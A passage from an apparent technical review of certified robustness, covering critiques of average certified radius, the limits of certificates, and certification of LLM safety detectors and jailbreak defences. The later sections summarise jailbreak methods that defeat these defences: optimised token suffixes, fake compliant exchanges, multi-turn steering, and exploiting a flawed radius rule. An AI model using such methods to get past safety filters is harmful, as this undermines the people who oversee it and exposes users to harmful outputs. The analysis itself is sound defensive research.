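The radius σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) rises slowly with p_A when the vote is close and steeply when it is nearly unanimous. The slope is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. If the correct class has less than half of the votes, CERTIFY gives it no radius, so small increases in its share add nothing to the average.

With 100,000 draws, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the certified radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. The first change corrects the network's predictions on 0.9% of the noisy copies, and the second on 76%. A training method could therefore lower p_A from 0.76 to 0 on one image, losing the correct prediction, and keep the average radius the same by raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on another.

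As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't mean that the last 0.9% is easy to gain. Experiments are needed to determine whether training methods really sacrifice hard images to improve easy ones.

### Hard images under existing training methods

In these experiments, p_A means the share of an image's noisy copies that the base network classifies correctly, so it can be below 1/2. Images with p_A above 1/2 are called "easy" and the others "hard". After training, 20% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 images were hard, depending on the noise level and method.

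Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of p_A for seven training methods. The specialised methods left more images with p_A near 1 than ordinary noise augmentation did, but also more with p_A near 0. Noise augmentation was always the best method for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65, where certified radii are small.

They also measured how strongly each kind of image affects the weights, using the average length of the loss gradient for one image. The table is for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. SmoothMix trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, and CAT-RS is the confidence-aware training of Jeong, Kim and Shin.

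| Training | Gradient, hard images | Gradient, easy images | Easy divided by hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 22.67 | 10.10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.62 | 5.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 19.32 | 14.99 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.79 | 11.72 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 7.12 | 30.45 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Under noise augmentation, hard images have larger gradients than easy ones because their losses are larger. Every specialised method increases the gradients of easy images relative to those of hard images, and the method with the highest ACR does so most. A larger shift does not always come with a higher ACR, though, since the consistency method shifts less than SmoothAdv but has a higher ACR. Gradient length is also only a proxy for an image's influence, because gradients from different images can cancel.

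### Training that discards hard images

If ignoring hard images raises ACR, a method that deliberately ignores them should score well. Sun and colleagues made three changes to noise augmentation. The settings here are for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

1. Discard. After 70 of the 150 passes through the data, estimate p_A for each training image from 100 noisy copies, and drop every image below 0.4. This removed 20% of the training set.
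2. Reweight. Every ten passes, estimate a rough certified radius for each remaining image from 16 noisy copies, and train more often on images with larger radii.
3. Harder noise. If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, take up to six gradient steps to find noise of the same length that fools it. Gaussian noise has the same probability density at every point of a given length, so the new noise is as typical as the old.

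| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Discard only | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| Discard and reweight | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| Harder noise only | 0.701 | 63.4% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| Reweight and harder noise | 0.741 | 56.1% | 47.3% | 38.6% | 29.1% |
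| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

The full method raised ACR from 0.562 to 0.760, while accuracy at radius zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. The drop hardly affects ACR because, by the area rule, the losses at small radii subtract only about 0.02 and the gains at larger radii add about 0.21.

Most of the drop came with the harder noise, which trains the network to win nearly every vote on images it already gets right. Discarding hard images, on its own, lowered accuracy at radius zero by only 0.3 points and raised certified accuracy at all the larger radii. When added to the other two changes, it raised accuracy at radius zero from 56.1% to 59.3%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a focus on easy images can produce a record ACR, but it doesn't show that dropping hard images from training is harmful.

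The record's margin is also narrow. Over three runs, the method's mean ACR was 0.759 at σ = 0.5 and 0.561 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.757 and 0.562 for CAT-RS. Its lead is clear only at σ = 1.0, where it discarded 42% of the training images and scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues skipped the reweighting to save time. At σ = 0.5, ACR was 0.842, up from 0.733 with noise augmentation. This increase was 96.5% of the best earlier method's gain, and the share was 94.6% at σ = 0.25 and 85.2% at σ = 1.0. Accuracy at radius zero fell less than on CIFAR-10, from 57.2% to 55.5% at σ = 0.5, while certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 28.6% to 37.6%.

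One ImageNet result contradicts the broader claim that all leading methods give up accuracy on hard inputs. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS and noise augmentation both had 43.6% accuracy at radius zero, and CAT-RS had higher accuracy at each of the seven larger radii tested, so a higher ACR doesn't require lower accuracy at small radii.

### How far the field relied on ACR

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose randomized smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the base network and claimed the best results. Eight of these ten reported average certified radius (ACR), and seven of those had not improved certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues count those seven as claiming the best results on ACR alone. That is slightly harsh, because a paper can publish its full accuracy curve next to its ACR, as Zhai and colleagues did, and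 readers can then see at which radii the method does worse than others.

The progress was real, and Sun and colleagues accept that certified accuracy at large radii rose. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, noise augmentation certifies 9.4% of CIFAR-10 images and CAT-RS certifies 27.1%. If an attacker can make changes of that size, a certified radius of 0.3 is useless, so a developer should accept losing certificates on some images with small radii to certify nearly three times as many at 1.5. The extra 0.7σ of radius from the steep slope near p_A = 1 is also real protection.

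It is much less clear that this protection makes up for an image that the classifier now gets wrong. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns to recognise some difficult faces. Averaging makes the protection and the error interchangeable, whatever the application. A developer who knows which radius matters doesn't need ACR, because they can measure certified accuracy at that radius directly.

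### Five summaries of the same certificates

Suppose a test set has six images of cars and four of cats, σ = 0.5, and the vote shares for the correct class are known exactly.

- Classifier A has a share of 0.93 on every car and 0.80 on every cat.
- Classifier B has 0.999 on every car, 0.80 on two cats and 0.30 on the other two.
- Classifier C has the same ten values as B, but its two failures are one car and one cat. The other five cars and one cat have 0.999, and two cats have 0.80.

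Shares of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.999 give certified radii of 0.42, 0.74 and 1.55.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Images with p_A of at least 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Images with p_A of at least 0.99 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest decile of p_A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
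| Lowest decile of certified radius | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.25, cars | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.25, cats | 100% | 50% | 75% |

B and C have a much higher ACR than A, but ACR does not show that they misclassify a fifth of the images. Certified accuracy shows that A is better at small radii and worse at large ones, if the table includes both.

The full distribution of p_A, which Sun and colleagues recommend, contains all the information in the accuracy curve. With many draws, certified accuracy at radius R is the share of images with p_A of at least Φ(R/σ). *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this relation to calculate how much certified accuracy falls, on average, with fewer draws. The distribution also covers images with p_A below 1/2, and it can be used to calculate the expected certified accuracy for a different number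 of draws without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 draws and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. For the network trained with all three changes, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images meet this requirement, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% in the standard test with 100,000 draws and α = 0.001.

By this standard, one network is better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with certified radii above that threshold. Many pairs, including A and B, can't be ranked this way, which is inconvenient for a leaderboard but accurately reflects the trade-off between them.

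Distributions of p_A are hard to compare across noise levels, because a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, for a fixed sampling budget. This suits a developer who chooses a radius first and then trains for it. However, the resulting curve combines several networks, and there may be no single network that comes close to it at every radius.

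The lowest decile, the value that a tenth of the images fall at or below, reflects how a network does on its worst inputs, and it correctly separates A from B. But the lowest decile of the radius is zero for any network that misclassifies more than 10% of the images. That includes every CIFAR-10 network in the tables above, so the measure couldn't rank them. The lowest decile of p_A could rank them, but a p_A below 1/2 doesn't certify the correct class.

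Only the results by class distinguish B from C. However, these results can be similar across classes when the hard images share some other feature, such as poor lighting, so they are best reported alongside the accuracy curve.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers report certified accuracy at several radii. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which introduced UCAN, does so with the standard sampling settings. Lin and colleagues use the same format, but their radii lack a valid proof. Khilji and colleagues list the share of images with any positive radius separately from the shares that are both correct and certified above each threshold. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers at only one l2 radius, 0.25, so it doesn't show their certified accuracy at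 larger radii.

In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025), Jin, Huang and colleagues try to raise the certified accuracy of the class where it is lowest. They tabulate how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. The largest column sum of this table is the worst class's error rate, which they reduce indirectly by penalizing the table's largest eigenvalue. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) distinguishes the share of all inputs that are certified and correct from the share of certified inputs that are correct. Confusingly, it abbreviates the first, "absolute certified accuracy", as ACR.

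*Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) still uses the average certified radius, divided by σ, as a main measure for models that store facts as vectors.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) claims the best ACR so far and doesn't cite the critique. Its reported ACR is also inconsistent with its certified accuracies. The paper counts misclassified images as zero, as is usual, and reports an ACR of 1.122 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Under this definition, ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The paper's certified accuracy falls from 75.2% at radius zero to 32.0% at 1.5, and its 10,000 draws cannot certify a radius above 1.60. The area under this curve is about 0.84 and can't exceed 0.90.

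Dividing 0.84 by the accuracy of 75.2% gives almost exactly the reported value, so that value seems to be an average over only the correctly classified images. This version is worse than ordinary ACR, because misclassifying an image that had a small radius can raise a network's score. In the example with cars and cats, averaging this way would raise classifier B's score from 1.01 to 1.26 and leave A's at 0.61.

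As of December 2026, no rebuttal of the critique seems to have been published. Sun, Mao and Vechev, who wrote the critique with a fourth author, followed its advice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which reports certified accuracy at each radius and leaves ACR out of its main tables. Their method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image, and certifies that this choice stays the same throughout a ball around the image. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of σ and for the predicted class. This avoids the invalid proofs of earlier methods with varying noise.

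On ImageNet, this method certified 48.0% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method of its kind. At a radius of 2.0, it certified only 17.0%, compared with 25.2%. A single average would not have shown that reversal. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, the second classifier sends each image to one of two specialised networks. The specialist for large radii is a network from the ACR critique, trained to concentrate on easy images. It is a poor choice as the only classifier, but a good one for images that can support a large radius.

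## When a valid certificate is enough

A certificate is correct if its proof holds, its sampling was valid, and it applies to the classifier that users get. Whether a correct certificate makes a system safe depends on other facts, such as whether the prediction is right and whether an attacker has to stay within the perturbation set.

### Certified and wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet give a model security. One reason is that a certified prediction can be wrong. Their example is a constant classifier, which returns the same class for every input with a vote share of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, nine in ten of these certified predictions are wrong.

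Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so this classifier would score 10%. That answers the objection for benchmarks, where every image has a label, but the user of a deployed system has no labels and sees only that a prediction has a certificate. For two smoothed ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the share of predictions that are certified and the share that are both certified and correct. Dividing the second by the first gives how often a certified prediction is right.

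| Network | l2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Correct among the certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |
| Vision transformer with denoising | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Vision transformer with denoising | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 81% |

At a radius of 0.25, the transformer has the higher certified accuracy, but it also certifies a wrong answer on 23.7% of all images, compared with 11.3% for the ResNet. Someone who assumes that certified answers are correct would therefore be wrong about twice as often with the transformer. The last column is more useful to that person, as long as the incoming images resemble the test images.

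### Inputs that arrive already attacked

An attacker can also change an input before the system computes its certificate. The linear classifier from the first section has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The input (3, 1) belongs to class A and lies 1.6 from the boundary. An attacker who moves it 2.0 straight across the boundary lowers the score from 8 to −2. The classifier then returns the wrong class, B, with a correct certificate of radius 0.4.

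Cullen and colleagues correctly conclude that a certificate carries no information about whether someone has attacked the input. However, a certificate can show that any attack left the prediction unchanged, which is more useful to know. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most r, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of at least r. The original input must then lie inside the certified ball, so it would have received the same prediction. In the example, the certified radius of 0.4 is far below the attacker's limit of 2.0, so the system should not have relied on the certificate.

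A system should therefore compare each certified radius with the attacker's limit rather than accept any positive radius. If the perturbation set is not symmetric, the certificate must cover the reverse change. For example, if an attacker inserts words, the certificate must cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original text.

The limit r is the weak point. Researchers usually justify it by assuming that the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. If a program processes uploaded images that no person ever looks at, the attacker is free to make changes larger than r.

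Cullen and colleagues also suggest that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal a system can act on, which seems too strong. The ResNet in the table left 35% of ordinary images without a certificate at a radius of 0.25, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. Their warning that attackers can learn from certificates where not to search is fair, but it matters mainly when the attacker lacks the network's weights, because an attacker who has them can compute the certificates.

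### Changes outside the ball

A certificate in one norm gives only limited protection in another. Cullen and colleagues prove that an l_p certificate with radius R, for inputs with d values, guarantees an l_q radius of only

R × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

An l-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031. Changing a single colour value by 9/255 moves the image outside the certified set, even though the l2 size of this change is tiny.

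Many everyday changes to an image lie outside every ball that current methods can certify. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ten brightness steps is a change of 10/255 in the l-infinity norm and 2.17 in the l2 norm. Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range, which is a change of 9.8 in the l2 norm. Rotations also cause large l2 changes because they move every edge.

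A defence for a language model can work against one kind of change to a request and fail against another. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for Vicuna-7B that randomly replaces a quarter of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a request and then has a second model repair the text. The test used 50 harmful requests and counted refusals by looking for standard phrases. Under an attack that appends 20 optimised tokens, Vicuna refused 0% of the requests without the defence and 98% with it. Under an attack that adds sample exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests, Vicuna refused 66% without the defence and 16% with it.

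A perturbation set can also be too large. If two inputs with different correct answers are a distance D apart and the model classifies both correctly, their certified radii can't add up to more than D. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart the inputs in a dataset are. In text, changing a single word can change the right answer, so even a very small perturbation set can be too large.

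### Certificates for language models

Text is made of discrete tokens, so Gaussian noise doesn't apply to it directly. Smoothing methods for text delete, mask or replace random tokens, and they certify that the prediction stays the same under up to a certain number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025), for instance, replaces random words with similar ones to certify classifiers against changes to a few words.

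*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions by deleting random tokens, at a higher rate for longer texts. On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average over earlier methods. The paper also reports that the number of texts in the median certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A radius only a few tokens larger can produce growth on that scale, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token text has about 10^33 variants that differ in five tokens.

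*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies an earlier version of this method to a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The classifier is correct and certified against one edit on 84.7% of items, three edits on 60.3% and five edits on 14.5%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning in one edit and a faithful paraphrase may take thirty.

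Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. One version masks each token with probability β = 0.1 and flags the request if the share of masked copies judged harmful is above a threshold. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. The original and altered requests look identical whenever the masks happen to cover all d of them, which has probability β^d. If the share judged harmful was p_A before the attack, it is therefore still at least

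p_A − (1 − β^d).

Even with p_A = 1, this guarantees a share of only 10% after one change, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. Chen and colleagues get positive radii by setting the threshold at 0.0046%, which they chose by testing harmless prompts. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. In a test of a few configurations, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero, as expected from the formula. The low threshold also means the detector takes a lot of compute to run, because at a share of 0.0046% only one masked copy in about 22,000 would be judged harmful.

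Larger radii would not necessarily be better. According to the researchers' annotation, a detector that was always right could have an average radius of at most 2.12 tokens on these requests, because slightly larger edits can make a request harmless. In a separate test, the noise never hid the first ten tokens, and the certified radius became infinite when it hid all the others. Like the constant classifier, the detector was then robust because its verdict no longer depended on what the attacker wrote. These certificates also cover only the detector's verdict, not the output of the language model behind it.

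In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) mask tokens in the user's message but leave the system prompt and chat template intact, because they assume an attacker can't change those. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a customer of an online service, but false if the attacker runs the model on their own computer. The method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

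However, the rule that their algorithm uses to compute the radius is too weak. Let P be the chance that a noisy copy contains none of the altered tokens. The rule requires the winning answer's lead, as a share of the votes, to exceed 1 − 2P, but a valid proof needs a lead above 2 − 2P. Suppose a message has three tokens and each noisy copy keeps a different one. If the model refuses on the first two copies and complies on the third, refusal leads by 1/3. For one altered token, P is 2/3, so the rule grants a certificate. But an attacker who changes the first token can make the model comply on the copy that keeps it, and compliance then wins by two votes to one.

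Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, for a defence called SmoothLLM, assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters change. The paper instead allows a small probability that the attack still works. This is more realistic, but an attack made of ordinary sentences could still work after many of its characters change, and then neither certificate would apply.

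Conversations add a further difficulty, because the attacker can try again at every turn. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from the bound that if a model stays safe with probability at least p at each turn, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this guarantees about 90% over two turns, 60% over ten and 8% over fifty.

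They propose improving the bound to β^k, where β is the minimum probability that the model stays safe at a turn and also keeps most of its safety margin. They say this helps when β is larger than p, but β can never be larger than p because it requires the model to stay safe and also keep that margin. The new bound is therefore never better than the old one. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to reference messages, such as five changed characters, and not an attacker who steers a conversation step by step with ordinary sentences. Liu and colleagues describe one such attack that succeeded almost every time in fewer than ten turns.

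### One input and a share of inputs

"Certified robustness" can refer to a certificate for a single input or to certified accuracy, which is measured over a test set. A certificate computed for a particular input requires no assumption about where that input came from. But using certified accuracy to predict how often future inputs will be both correctly classified and certified requires assuming, as in any survey, that the sample is representative.

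Take the 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet images. For a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 500) = 0.022,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 percentage points, either way. The true share is plausibly anywhere from 44.6% to 53.4%. Halving this interval would take four times as many images. The sample also says almost nothing about individual classes. ImageNet has 1,000 of them, so at least half had no image in the test.

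A perfect test record also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a developer checks n independent certified predictions and finds that all of them are right. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 500 clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

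These calculations fail if the tests are not independent or do not resemble later use. Three thousand video frames from one drive down one street are closer to a single test than to 3,000. The calculations also fail if the developer used the same test images to choose the network or its settings, as in the comparisons of certified training. No test of this kind puts an upper bound on the failure rate for inputs an attacker selects.

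### Robust overfitting

Figures from the training set are worse evidence than figures from a test set, especially for robustness. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue until the training loss is close to zero without harming accuracy on new images. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss under attack keeps falling on the training images while the error rate under attack rises on test images, which they called robust overfitting.

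| Images | Norm and radius | Lowest test error under attack during training | Test error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | l2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen steady progress. On CIFAR-10, the best network appeared shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Stopping there brought plain adversarial training to 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a later method that had seemed a large improvement. Larger networks didn't solve the problem, and none of the standard remedies that Rice and colleagues tested individually clearly beat stopping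 early. Choosing when to stop requires images used in neither training nor the final test.

The size of the perturbation set matters too. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports much milder overfitting on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 than at 8/255.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces part of the problem to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of several designs, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds. They stopped training each network when it was most robust, then looked for training images that all 60 networks of a design got wrong. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small design, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so most are not simply mislabelled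 or corrupted.

Lee and Chung argue that an image the network can't learn robustly keeps producing a high loss until training lowers it by memorising accidental details of that image. These details then interfere with the robust features the network has already learned. Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network that they deliberately prevent from using one of two robust features. Their evidence from real networks is correlational. Student networks that learned from a robust teacher tended to become more robust if the teacher was unsure about the unlearnable images.

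A theorem in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) fits this account. In a simple model, adding hard examples to adversarial training raises ordinary accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

However, a very low training loss under attack does not guarantee failure on new inputs. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) construct networks that have almost no training error under attack and still do well under attack on new inputs, provided that the data are clean and the classes well separated. They also find that some gap between training and test performance under attack is unavoidable. Their result shows that such networks exist, but not that training will find them.

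All this concerns how many new inputs will be robust. If a sound method certifies a new input after training, robust overfitting does not weaken that certificate.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Two recent approaches prove guarantees about future inputs instead of relying on informal trust in test results. The first is the calibrated predictor from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, which approves an input if the network's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. It guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs (5% in the experiments) will be approved even though an attacker has changed their predictions.

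To set the threshold, the method runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images held out from training. It counts the images that the full certificate rejects and the threshold would approve. These images are unaltered, while future inputs may be under attack, so the permitted share has to be lower than 5%. By the half-space argument, a perturbation of length r can raise an approval rate to 5% only if the rate was at least

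Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

before the attack. With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The method also adds one imaginary failure to the count as a margin of safety. With 200 calibration images, it can therefore tolerate four false approvals at the smaller radius. At the larger one, even 500 images without a single false approval are too few. It would need about 1,200.

On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the predictor approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing, and 2.3% of all images were false approvals. The complete procedure took 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. But the guarantee limits false approvals to 5% of all inputs, so if the predictor approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false.

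This guarantee is useful to an operator who screens millions of images and cares about the total number of mistakes, but much less useful to a patient whose single scan the system approves. It holds only if the attacker, who may perturb the inputs, cannot choose which inputs arrive. It also does not establish whether the original prediction was right.

The second approach bounds how far the average loss on new inputs can exceed the average training loss. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applies certification to the training process instead of the input. Its method tracks a set of possible weights through training, large enough to include every network that could result from replacing up to k training examples. If the loss varies little across this set, the network can't depend heavily on any k examples, which limits how much it can have memorised.

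From these sets they compute B, a bound on how much replacing one example can change the loss, with an allowance for how this sensitivity differs between training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap between the loss on new inputs and the training loss is then at most

B × exp(√(½ ln(1/δ)) + 1/8)

at their default setting. For δ = 0.05, the second factor is 3.9, however large the training set is. The experiments range from toy data to small classifiers trained on top of language models such as Gemma 4. The bounds are far tighter than earlier sound ones, but they loosen as networks get deeper.

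The expectation averages over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, so the theorem describes a training procedure. The gap for the one network the developer actually trained could be larger. The theorem helps developers compare procedures, but for a user worried about one input, it has the same limitation as any average loss. If the loss is a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, though, a low average over new inputs would limit the share of them that lack a certificate.

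### A checklist

A valid certificate supports a claim of safety if the following conditions hold.

- **Classifier:** The certificate covers the classifier and the decision that matter in use, such as the system's final answer and not just a detector's verdict.
- **Label:** There is separate evidence, from labelled inputs like those in use, that certified predictions are usually right.
- **Attacker:** The perturbation set contains every change that the attacker can make, and something enforces that limit.
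- **Meaning:** The set contains no change that alters the correct answer.
- **Input:** The system computes the certificate for the input that arrives, and the radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit.
- **Shares:** Any claim about future inputs comes from independent, representative tests that played no part in training or in choosing the network, and it includes an interval.
- **Averages:** If the guarantee holds only on average, the people relying on it care about the average and can tolerate failures that fall on one group.
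- **Fallback:** The system has a safe way to handle inputs without a certificate, including ordinary ones.
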